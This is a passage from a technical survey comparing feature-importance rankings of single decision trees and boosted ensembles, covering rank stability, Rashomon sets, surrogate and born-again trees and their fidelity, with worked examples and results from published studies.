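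Over all 57 features ρ is only 0.68, because the tree gives the other 44 a score of zero and so cannot rank them. Those 44 include seven of the boosted model's top 20: "your", the total number of capital letters, "you", "money", "will", "re" and the opening bracket. The tree may omit the total number of capitals because of masking, since it already uses the average and longest runs of capitals. Pruning also matters, as a much larger tree, grown on all 4,601 e-mails and hardly pruned, uses 27 features, including all seven.

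The leading features show the opposite problem. Both models have the same top four, but the boosted model orders them !, $, "hp", "remove", and the tree orders them $, "remove", !, "hp". Three of the six pairs are reversed, so both ρ and τ are exactly 0 within this group. Either model can therefore be used to find the four most important features, but the single most important one depends on the model.

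The dollar sign's lead is partly due to its position at the top of the tree, where it gets any credit that it shares with other features. "Remove" and the exclamation mark can only gain importance from splits on the e-mails that the $ split sends to the left. In the boosted model, each new tree can start again from all the e-mails.

The spam data may be a favourable case for this comparison. Boosted stumps have an error of 4.7%, compared with 4.5% for the model with five-leaf trees, so interactions between features add little to the predictions. In the fever and cough example, by contrast, a strong interaction made gain depend on the order of the splits.

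### Studies that score both kinds of model

Few published studies measure how closely a single tree's ranking agrees with a boosted model's. Many others report importances for several models, but they usually compare ensembles with each other or use a different score for each model.

Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021), in *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*, come closest, although their data are simulated. Their first experiment has six features, of which X₁, X₂ and X₃ are noise. The target comes from a small tree that splits on the yes-or-no feature X₆ first, then on X₄ on one side and on X₅ on the other. They trained a pruned CART tree and an XGBoost model on up to 5,000 rows and averaged the importance shares over 2,000 repetitions. With 5,000 rows and little noise in the target, the results were:

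| Feature | True share | CART | XGBoost's own score | SHAP importance in XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₆ | 80% | 79.3% | 91.9% | 52.6% |
| X₅ | 10% | 10.6% | 3.4% | 13.6% |
| X₄ | 10% | 10.1% | 1.9% | 14.1% |
| X₁, X₂ and X₃ together | 0% | 0.03% | 2.8% | 19.7% |

CART and XGBoost rank the informative features in the same order and put the noise features last, but the shares they assign differ greatly. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise did not change the order, but it left X₄'s share in XGBoost (4.4%) barely above that of the strongest noise feature (3.6%). These shares are averages over many repetitions, so the two features could easily swap ranks in a single run.

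Dunn and colleagues conclude that XGBoost, with or without SHAP, is ineffective for feature selection. Part of the contrast with CART probably comes from the choice of score. They describe importance as the improvement from each use of a feature, summarised over the whole model, which could mean total or average gain. Total gain should give X₄ about an eighth of X₆'s score, or a sixteenth if the trees are stumps, and splits on noise would tend to raise that fraction, but in the table it is only one forty-eighth. Average gain would explain this, because X₄, like floor area in the house-price example, can have many small splits that lower its average. If they used average gain, the experiment compares CART's total with XGBoost's average.

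The design also favours a single tree, because the target is a small tree that CART can reproduce exactly. A second experiment used larger random trees, with up to 15 splits on three of seven features. XGBoost again gave more importance to the unused features than CART did, but their share approached zero at 5,000 rows. At that size the two models were almost equally accurate, at 99.8% for XGBoost and 99.7% for CART. In a third experiment, where the features had different numbers of distinct values, CART's scores converged more slowly. Optimal Trees, which chooses all the splits of a single tree together instead of one at a time, did best throughout. All three authors work for Interpretable AI, the company that develops it.

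In *The impact of feature importance methods on the interpretation of defect classifiers*, Rajbahadur, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained six classifiers from different families on 18 datasets that record which parts of a program contain defects. They compared the feature rankings using Kendall's τ and W and the overlap of the top one and top three features. On the same dataset, the classifiers' built-in importance scores gave "vastly different" rankings, often with a different feature in first place.

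Such a difference could come from the model or from the definition of the score, since both change from one classifier to the next. SHAP and permutation importance, two methods that work on any model, agreed strongly with each other when applied to the same classifier. The built-in scores agreed less well with these two, and for two classifiers even the top feature could change. Removing interactions from the data with a simple feature-selection method brought the built-in scores closer to SHAP and permutation importance, but hardly improved the agreement among the built-in scores.

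The choice of importance method can affect what researchers in a field believe. Rajbahadur and colleagues describe two earlier studies of whether measures of a program's dependency network predict defects. One used a test built into logistic regression and found a strong relationship, while the other used a method that works on any model and found a negligible one. The conflict could come from the data or just from the different scoring methods. Only four of the 29 studies that Rajbahadur and colleagues surveyed explained their choice of importance method.

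Ribeiro, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Does Dataset Complexity Matters for Model Explainers?*, show how much a feature ranking can depend on the scoring method alone. They trained a random forest and a boosted model on each of 41 datasets and ranked the features of every model with six explanation tools, including SHAP and ELI5. In their printed example, the tools all ranked the features of the same boosted model for a breast cancer dataset, yet the Spearman correlations between the rankings are low or close to zero. A tree and an ensemble scored by two different tools could therefore have nearly unrelated rankings even if they used the features in the same way.

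At the other extreme, six models in *Explainable Software Defect Prediction from Cross Company Project Metrics Using Machine Learning* (2023) all ranked defect density first and the size of the software second. The three most accurate models also agreed on the third feature when scored with SHAP. Defect density is normally the number of defects divided by size, so these two features almost determine how many defects a program has. Any reasonable model would find them, so agreement on such data is weak evidence that rankings would agree in harder cases.

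Ensembles can also disagree with each other. *Are You an Introvert or Extrovert?* (So, 2020) used the ten best of 94 survey items to predict how 7,161 people described themselves. Boosting concentrated importance on a few items and gave one of the ten a score of zero. A random forest gave all ten scores between 75 and 100, on a scale where the top item gets 100. The two models were about equally accurate (73.8% and 72.0% on test data).

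According to So, the contrast comes from how the two algorithms work. However, an earlier forest trained on all 94 items gave the same ten items scores from 13 to 100. Removing weak items should not by itself make the remaining ten look almost equally important, so the way importance was scored may have changed as well as the model.

### Rankings that change on retraining

The importance rankings of a tree and an ensemble can have a low correlation even when the two models use the data in similar ways. If either ranking changes a lot from one training run to the next, it cannot consistently agree with the other.

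A comparison of feature rankings from single trees and boosted models should also report how well each method's rankings agree across training samples. Suppose rankings from trees trained on different samples correlate at 0.5, and those from boosted models correlate at 0.78. If both are noisy versions of the same underlying ranking, a tree's ranking and a boosted model's should correlate at about √(0.5 × 0.78) = 0.62. A study that found 0.62 would then have no evidence of a real difference between the methods. This calculation comes from the theory of measurement error and is only a rough guide here.

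Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, measured both kinds of agreement. Their models predict whether a shipment of medical supplies travels by air rather than by truck or ship. The data cover 5,964 shipments with 47 features, 43 of which are yes-or-no columns for the destination country or product group. They compared logistic regression, three neural networks, a random forest and gradient boosting, but did not include a standalone decision tree.

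For the stability test they trained each model 20 times, each time on a different random 80% of the shipments. They ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value and compared all 190 pairs of runs:

| Model | Mean Spearman correlation over all 47 features | Mean Jaccard similarity of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.92 | not reported |
| Random forest and gradient boosting | 0.76 to 0.79 | 0.76 (forest), 0.80 (boosting) |
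| Baseline neural network | not reported | 0.38 |

A Jaccard similarity of 0.80 means that two boosted models typically shared four or all five of their top features. Their rankings of the full feature list correlated less than those of logistic regression, because the many features with almost no importance changed places at random. New data would probably change the rankings more than these figures suggest, since any two training samples shared about 80% of their rows. However, each run calculated SHAP values for only 100 test shipments, which adds some variation of its own.

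Balfaqih and Arief then averaged each model's importances over the 20 runs and compared the models. Over all 47 features, the correlations between models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98. The Jaccard similarity of the top five features averaged only 0.44, or roughly three shared features out of five, and for one pair of models it was 0.11, or one shared feature. Yet the models' test accuracies were all between 83.3% and 86.8%.

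The models did rely on different features. Replacing a model's top five features with their average values changed its predicted probabilities by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. Logistic regression and the two smaller neural networks relied heavily on the destination, while the tree ensembles and the largest network relied more on quantity, price, weight and value.

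### How a high correlation can hide disagreement at the top

Most of the 47 freight features have very little importance in every model. A correlation over the full list gives this agreement a lot of weight, because it counts a feature in 40th position as much as one in first.

If the top five features in a ranking of 47 swap places with the next five, and the order within each group stays the same, ten features move five positions each, so Σd² = 250. Spearman's ρ between the two rankings is then 0.99, and Kendall's τ is 0.95. But two analysts who each kept the top five features, one from each ranking, would have no features in common.

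Rank correlations can also be low when two rankings agree on the most important features. If the top five features keep their ranks and the other 42 are shuffled at random, ρ averages only 0.29 and τ only 0.20, although someone choosing five features would pick the same ones from either ranking.

Top-k overlap depends on where the list is cut. On the spam data, the tree and the ensemble rank different features first, but they share two of their top three and have the same features in their top four and top six. They share eight of the top ten, because the tree's top ten leaves out "your" and the total number of capitals. A comparison should therefore give the overlap for several values of k, along with a correlation over the full list. Showing the scores also helps, because a swap between features with 2.1% and 2.0% of the importance hardly matters.

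### Many good trees instead of one

Single trees are especially unstable because every split depends on the ones above it. If a slightly different sample changes the first split, every later split divides different groups of rows. In the textbook's spam example, penalizing misclassified genuine e-mail five times as heavily changed the lower splits of a tree of the same size, though the top few stayed the same.

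Many trees may also fit the same data about equally well, which is called the Rashomon effect. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, studied it with 124 rows from a standard artificial classification problem. They drew 500 samples of the same size from these rows, with replacement. For each sample, they found the Rashomon set, which is every model whose loss is within a fixed margin of the best one. The size of this set ranged from ten models to more than ten thousand across the samples.

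Feature importance varied just as widely. In one sample, the importance of X₂ ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good models, so some of them did not rely on it. In another sample, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which would make X₂ essential. Two researchers with slightly different data could reach opposite conclusions even if both considered every good model.

Donnelly and colleagues therefore combine both sources of variation:

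1. Draw a new sample of the rows with replacement.
2. Find all the models in its Rashomon set.
3. Calculate the importance of the feature in each of these models.
4. For every value k, record the fraction of the models in which the importance is at most k.
5. Repeat with many samples and average these fractions.

The result is a distribution of importance for each feature instead of one number. Averaging the fractions gives every sample the same weight. Suppose one sample has ten good trees, two of which rely on a feature, and another has 1,000 good trees, 900 of which do. The average is (20% + 90%)/2 = 55%. Pooling all 1,010 trees would give 89%, because nearly all of them come from the second sample.

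The method works with most importance scores, including SHAP and permutation importance. It assumes that models with nearly the right loss also have nearly the right importances, which is needed to connect the distribution with the process that produced the data. It also needs a complete list of the good models, which is feasible for small decision trees but not for boosted ensembles with thousands of splits. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends the method because replacing a single row can be enough to change an importance estimate.

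A set of good trees is a better starting point than one tree for comparison with a boosted model. If a feature ranks near the top in almost all good trees but low in the ensemble, the two kinds of model use it differently. If its rank varies from top to bottom across the good trees, a single tree's agreement or disagreement with the ensemble is largely luck.

Resampling cannot correct for features missing from the data. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* notes that a feature's importance depends heavily on which other features the model can use, and develops a method, based on sets of good models, for cases where relevant features were never recorded.

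### Scoring the whole ensemble or averaging its members

*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) shows that if one model is unreliable, it can be better to train several, average their predictions and score the combined model than to score each model separately and average the importance scores.

Their main example is leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO), the increase in test error when a model is retrained without the feature. Suppose removing the feature would increase the best possible model's error by 1. A real model also has error from fitting noise, say 4 with the feature and 3 without it. Its LOCO score is then 1 + 3 − 4 = 0, so the feature looks useless. Averaging the scores of ten such models still gives 0.

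Averaging the predictions of the ten models removes much of the additional error. If their errors from noise are independent, only a tenth of it remains, and the score of the combined model is 1 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.9. For B models whose predictions have correlation r, the error in the score shrinks by the factor

r + (1 − r)/B

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55, so the score would be 0.45. The formula holds for squared error, apart from random variation from the limited number of test rows.

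Paillard and colleagues confirmed the advantage on three simulated datasets with 20 features, using neural networks and forests of fully grown trees. They also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank, a large health study. Their ensemble of ten LightGBM models, each trained on a different resample of the participants, explained 62% of the variance, while the individual models explained 54% on average. Scoring the ensemble showed more clearly the importance of two proteins with a known connection to insulin and fat mass. When the individual models' scores were averaged instead, the error bars for these proteins largely overlapped zero.

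The advantage is large for LOCO and for SAGE, a Shapley-based measure of predictive value, because both compare the errors of models that use different sets of features. Permutation importance evaluates the same model before and after shuffling a column, so most of the additional error cancels, and averaging the scores works almost as well.

These results concern ensembles whose members each predict the target independently, as in a random forest but not in boosting. Total gain is also a sum over individual splits, so it can't be calculated separately for the combined predictions. The two strategies would differ only if gain were replaced by a score that measures the finished model.

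The results do not conflict with Caraker and colleagues' advice to average SHAP values over many models. Because SHAP values add across models, their average is exactly the SHAP value of the averaged model, as long as the analyst takes absolute values only after averaging.

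## Replacing the ensemble with one readable tree

A tree trained on the same data as an ensemble is a separate model, and its predictions can differ from the ensemble's for many rows. To describe the ensemble itself, an analyst can train a surrogate tree, which is fitted to the ensemble's predictions instead of the targets.

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate tree reproduces the ensemble's predictions. *Combining SHAP-driven Co-clustering and Shallow Decision Trees to Explain XGBoost* (Pensa, Crombach and colleagues, 2025) measures it for classifiers as the share of test rows for which the tree and the ensemble predict the same class. For numerical predictions, one can use the fraction of the variance in the ensemble's predictions that the tree explains.

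After four rounds, the four-row model predicts −3.125, −2.125, 2.125 and 3.125. A stump fitted to these predictions splits on x₁, as a stump fitted to the targets does, but has different leaf values:

| Stump | Leaf values | Variance explained in the ensemble's predictions | Variance explained in the targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the targets | −3 and 3 | 94.5% | 90.0% |
| Fitted to the ensemble | −2.625 and 2.625 | 96.5% | 88.6% |

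Similar accuracy is weak evidence that a tree describes the ensemble. With two classes, exactly one model is right whenever the tree and the ensemble disagree, so their accuracies can differ by at most the share of rows on which they disagree (100% minus the fidelity), and often differ by much less. *A Rectification-Based Approach for Distilling Boosted Trees into Decision Trees* (Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.0% accuracy for XGBoost and 87.5% for an ordinary tree on bank marketing data, yet the two disagreed on 9% of the test rows.

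A tree fitted to the data runs short of rows after a few levels, but a surrogate can avoid this because the ensemble can label as many invented rows as the surrogate needs. Breiman and Shang proposed this approach in 1996 under the name "born again trees". *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation* (Zhou and Hooker, 2016) added a way of choosing splits that makes the surrogate's structure more stable. However, invented rows may combine values that never occur together.

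A tree with high fidelity to the ensemble on a sample of rows can still disagree with it on other inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this empirical fidelity from exact equality over the whole feature space.

### Born-again trees

Audemard and colleagues give an example of a boosted model small enough for a single tree to copy exactly. The model has two trees and decides on loan applications using the applicant's salary (in thousands of dollars), whether they have a permanent job and whether they have repaid an earlier loan. It approves the loan if the two trees' outputs add up to more than zero.

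| Salary | Permanent job | Earlier loan repaid | First tree | Second tree | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | Either | Either | −1 | −2 | −3 | Refuse |
| 20 to 30 | Either | Either | −1 | 1 | 0 | Refuse |
| Above 30 | No | No | −1 | −1 | −2 | Refuse |
| Above 30 | No | Yes | 1 | −1 | 0 | Refuse |
| Above 30 | Yes | No | −1 | 2 | 1 | Approve |
| Above 30 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 2 | 3 | Approve |

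The model approves exactly the applicants who earn more than 30 and have a permanent job. A tree needs three leaves to reproduce every decision, and six to reproduce the sums as well.

Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, find the smallest tree that predicts the same class as an ensemble for every possible row. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Collect all the thresholds in the ensemble. They divide the feature space into boxes, called cells, and the ensemble's prediction is constant within each cell. The loan model has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cells.
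2. If all the cells in a region have the same class, cover the region with one leaf.
3. Otherwise, try every threshold as a split, find the smallest tree for each side in the same way, and keep the best split.
4. Store the answer for each region, since different sequences of splits can lead to the same region.

If size means depth, and Φ is the depth of the smallest tree for a region, then for any region with more than one class

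Φ(region) = min [1 + max(Φ(left side), Φ(right side))], taken over all possible splits

Eight features with ten levels each can produce 100 million cells and more than 80 trillion regions. Bounds on the depth let the algorithm skip most of the regions. Vidal and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Even checking that a given tree matches the ensemble everywhere is NP-hard.

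They tested the method on random forests of ten trees with a maximum depth of three, after grouping each continuous feature into ten levels. The next table gives averages over ten training runs for the trees of minimum depth.

| Data | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the exact tree | Leaves after pruning | Accuracy of forest and exact tree | Accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 35.9 | 95.3% | 94.6% |
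| COMPAS (reoffending) | 46.7 | 119.9 | 31.2 | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| FICO (credit risk) | 47.3 | 71.3 | 15.8 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Pima (diabetes) | 53.7 | 460.1 | 79.0 | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| Seeds | 55.7 | 450.9 | 21.5 | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Average | 51.2 | 567.0 | 32.8 | 80.4% | 80.3% |

The exact trees have 100% fidelity by construction, but on average they have 11 times as many leaves as the forest. Trees built to minimise the number of leaves instead of the depth still have 227 leaves on average. Most of these leaves describe how the forest would treat rows absent from the training data, including impossible ones such as pregnant men. Pruning removes every split that has no training rows on one side. The pruned tree still matches the forest on all training rows, but no longer on every possible row.

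Boosted models are usually much larger than these forests. *An Efficient Compilation-Based Approach to Explaining Random Forests Through Decision Trees* (Murtovi, Schlüter and Steffen, 2025) builds an exact tree by replacing each leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second, then each leaf of the result with a copy of the third, and so on. Without simplification, ten full trees of depth three would produce 8¹⁰ leaves, or about a billion. Many of the paths to these leaves contain contradictory conditions and can be removed, but every additional tree multiplies the number of possible paths.

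Vidal and colleagues also offer a faster version that is still exact but doesn't guarantee the smallest tree. Audemard and colleagues tried it on small random forests for their own 13 datasets, with a limit of four hours. It finished on two of them, producing trees with 281,752 and 7,806,968 nodes (splits and leaves together). The larger tree was for COMPAS, where Vidal and colleagues had needed only 120 leaves. The grouping into ten levels may explain much of that difference.

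Letting the tree approximate the forest rather than match it exactly helps more. In the thesis *Árvores BA aproximadas*, Suknaic (2021) limited approximate born-again trees to depth six, and their average accuracy stayed within 1 or 2% of the forest's, depending on the algorithm.

A single tree can be large even when the ensemble is simple. AIhub's *FIGS attaining XGBoost level performance with the interpretability and speed of CART* (2022) explains that a tree often repeats the same splits in different branches when the features' effects add up. The single tree for the four-row model repeats its split on x₂ in this way. If ten yes-or-no features add 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 to a prediction, ten stumps can represent the sum, but a single tree needs 1,024 leaves. FIGS avoids the repetition by growing a few trees and adding their outputs.

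### Approximating XGBoost with one tree

In *Approximating XGBoost with an interpretable decision tree*, Sagi and Rokach (2021) limit the tree's depth and accept some loss of fidelity. Their method first removes trees that contribute little to the ensemble. It then turns the paths of the remaining trees into conjunctions, such as "salary above 30 and permanent job", and merges them into one set that represents the whole ensemble. Finally, it arranges these conjunctions in a single tree. Sagi and Rokach report that the tree approximates XGBoost's performance "in some cases". In *Explainable decision forest* (2020), their earlier version for random forests, the tree usually came close to the forest's performance on 33 datasets.

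Pensa and colleagues tested the XGBoost version on 20 datasets and compared it with their own method. That method groups rows with similar SHAP values, selects the most important features for each group, and trains one shallow tree per group on XGBoost's predictions. Path length is the average number of splits that a row passes through.

| Data | XGBoost's accuracy | Fidelity of the single tree | Its path length | Fidelity of several small trees | Their path length |
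|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam e-mail | 95.7% | 94.7% | 10.0 | 95.4% | 3.0 |
| Breast cancer (Wisconsin) | 96.5% | 98.3% | 9.3 | 97.1% | 1.9 |
| Credit approval | 84.2% | 94.4% | 5.0 | 91.3% | 2.0 |
| Heart disease | 56.7% | 71.1% | 5.0 | 62.2% | 4.4 |
| Average of all 20 | 83.2% | 89.8% | 7.1 | 91.1% | 2.5 |

The two methods show a statistically significant difference in path length but not in fidelity. On one dataset of 47,621 rows, the single tree also took more than 53 hours to build, compared with 17 minutes for the small trees. Kronziel (2026) likewise finds, in *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, that surrogates for random forests generally have higher fidelity when they have more trees.

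A tree built from an ensemble should also beat a tree trained directly on the data to be worth the extra work. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) compared Sagi and Rokach's approach, applied to XGBoost, with an ordinary decision tree on ten datasets. Each method had the higher AUC (the probability that a model scores a random positive row above a random negative one) on five of them. The trees derived from XGBoost were often larger, averaging 37 leaves against 4 on German credit data and 72 against 6 on tic-tac-toe positions. These larger trees had a higher AUC on tic-tac-toe (0.77 against 0.71) but a lower one on the credit data (0.56 against 0.64).

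Audemard and colleagues start from an ordinary tree and correct it whenever it disagrees with XGBoost:

1. Take a row for which the tree and the boosted model predict different classes.
2. Find a few conditions met by this row that are enough to fix the boosted model's prediction, whatever the other features are.
3. Change the tree's prediction wherever these conditions hold, adding splits if necessary.
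4. Remove splits that have become redundant.

Suppose the initial loan tree approves an applicant who earns 25 and has a permanent job, but the boosted model refuses everyone who earns 30 or less. The low salary alone is then enough for the boosted model to refuse the loan. The correction replaces the tree's whole low-salary branch with one leaf that refuses the loan, which also fixes the prediction for other applicants. Each correction increases the number of possible rows on which the two models agree. Retraining the tree with additional labelled rows does not guarantee this, and in the experiments it sometimes lowered fidelity.

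In the next table, each run starts from a tree with a tuned depth and ends when the tree matches XGBoost's predictions on all test rows. The values are medians over ten initial trees, except for XGBoost's accuracy.

| Data | XGBoost's accuracy | Initial tree's accuracy | Initial fidelity | Initial nodes | Nodes at full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 88.0% | 87.5% | 90.8% | 408 | 9,322 |
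| Biodegradation | 84.7% | 81.8% | 86.8% | 30 | 57,826 |
| Heart disease (Cleveland) | 87.5% | 78.6% | 86.8% | 29 | 247 |
| COMPAS | 69.3% | 68.3% | 93.3% | 63 | 193 |

The final fidelity of 100% applies only to the test rows, which the method also used for the corrections, so fidelity on new rows would probably be lower. A tree with 57,826 nodes is too large to read, but software can use it. For the bank data, finding a minimal set of conditions behind one prediction took 0.6 seconds with a corrected tree and 102 seconds on average with XGBoost. With XGBoost, 54 of 100 attempts also exceeded the three-minute limit.

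### Using a boosted model to find a small tree

McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*, train their tree on the true targets and use a boosted model only to narrow the search. They look for the tree that minimises

share of training rows misclassified + λ × number of leaves

At λ = 0.001, an additional leaf has to correct at least 0.1% of the rows. Greedy training does not guarantee the best tree by this measure, while a complete search can take too long. One of their datasets has only nine features but 53,890 possible thresholds. The boosted model helps the search in three ways:

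- **Thresholds:** The method starts with the thresholds that the boosted model uses, removes the one with the lowest gain-based importance, retrains the model and repeats until training accuracy falls.
- **Depth:** The number and size of the boosted trees give a depth at which single trees are at least as flexible as the ensemble, such as 15 for 100 trees of depth three. This estimate is cautious, and the experiments mostly used limits of two to five.
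- **Errors:** For each group of rows, the search assumes that no subtree can make fewer errors than the boosted model does there, and stops when it finds one that does as well.

Masking does little harm here because the method retrains after every removal, so a masked threshold can gain importance once the threshold it correlates with is gone.

The method also limits how much accuracy the small tree can lose. Suppose the smallest tree that matches the reduced boosted model's training predictions has 37 leaves, and the search returns a tree with nine. At λ = 0.001, the small tree's training error can exceed the original boosted model's by at most 0.001 × (37 − 9), or 2.8 percentage points, provided the 37-leaf tree is within the depth limit. This guarantee is less useful when the boosted model itself performs poorly.

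On COMPAS, the method found a seven-leaf tree with 68.9% test accuracy in half a second and a nine-leaf tree with 69.6% in 35 seconds. Audemard and colleagues' XGBoost model reached 69.3% on a slightly smaller version of the dataset. McTavish and colleagues report that their trees sometimes beat the boosted model on test rows, because limiting the number of leaves reduces overfitting.

### One function drawn as two trees

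Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity may rank the features differently from the ensemble. Model A in the fever and cough example, with a risk of 80 only for patients with both symptoms, can split on either symptom first. Both versions have two splits and three leaves and make the same prediction for every patient, but the gains are swapped:

| First split | Gain of fever | Gain of cough |
|---|---|---|
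| Fever | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Cough | 3,200 | 1,600 |

Fidelity depends only on the predictions, so it cannot show which tree ranks the features correctly. Tree size does not help either, because both trees are the same size.

A born-again tree can differ from the ensemble in the same way, because the algorithm chooses splits that make the tree small and ignores their gain. In Vidal and colleagues' example for the seeds data, the smallest tree starts with a split that none of the forest's trees has at the top.

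The ensemble's predictions do not determine its feature ranking either. The boosted stumps for the correlated features A and B approached the same function at every learning rate, but A's share of total gain ranged from 55% to 95% across those rates. A surrogate tree that reproduces this function exactly has only one set of gains, so it cannot match all of these shares.

Scores that depend only on the predictions, such as permutation importance, carry over to the single tree if the analyst uses the same rows and shuffles. SHAP values also carry over if the method draws unknown features independently, but they may not with TreeSHAP's default. For the ten patients with correlated symptoms, putting cough at the top of the tree would change fever's value from 36 to 12 and cough's from 12 to 36.

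An exact surrogate has to split on every feature that can change the prediction, and the version with the fewest leaves splits on no others. For the loan decisions, that version splits on salary and the permanent job but not on the earlier loan. The boosted model also splits on the earlier loan, so that feature may have received gain during training even though it never changes a decision.

### What a tree adds to a list of scores

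A list of scores might show that salary is the most important feature in the loan model, followed by having a permanent job. The three-leaf tree also shows that the salary limit is 30, and that a permanent job makes no difference below it. An applicant who earns 25 can see that finding a permanent job would not be enough. Pensa and colleagues make the same comparison with SHAP values, which do not give the range of feature values that leads to a prediction.

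A path through the surrogate tree explains the ensemble's prediction only if the surrogate predicts the same class. Pensa and colleagues show the SHAP values instead of the path when their small tree disagrees with XGBoost on a row. Reporting fidelity for each leaf, a measure that *ReasonX* (2026) describes, also helps keep readers from trusting a weak leaf because the average is high. A surrogate with an overall fidelity of 95% could have 99% in a leaf with 900 rows and only 59% in another with 100.

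### When the small tree can be the model

If a small tree is nearly as accurate as the ensemble on new rows, the simplest option is to use the tree for predictions as well as explanations. Each path through the tree is then the actual rule behind a prediction, so the explanation always matches the model. The tree's importance scores also describe the model in use, though they still depend on the order of its splits.

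How much accuracy a single tree loses depends on the data. In Audemard and colleagues' 13 datasets, the boosted model's lead over a tuned tree ranged from 0.3 to 8.9 percentage points and was below 1.5 points in five of them. They left out datasets where boosting had no advantage, so a small tree may be good enough more often than these figures suggest.

Replacing the boosted model with the pruned tree in the textbook's spam filter would cause about 42 more mistakes per 1,000 e-mails, so it makes more sense to keep the boosted model and publish a surrogate tree along with its fidelity to that model.
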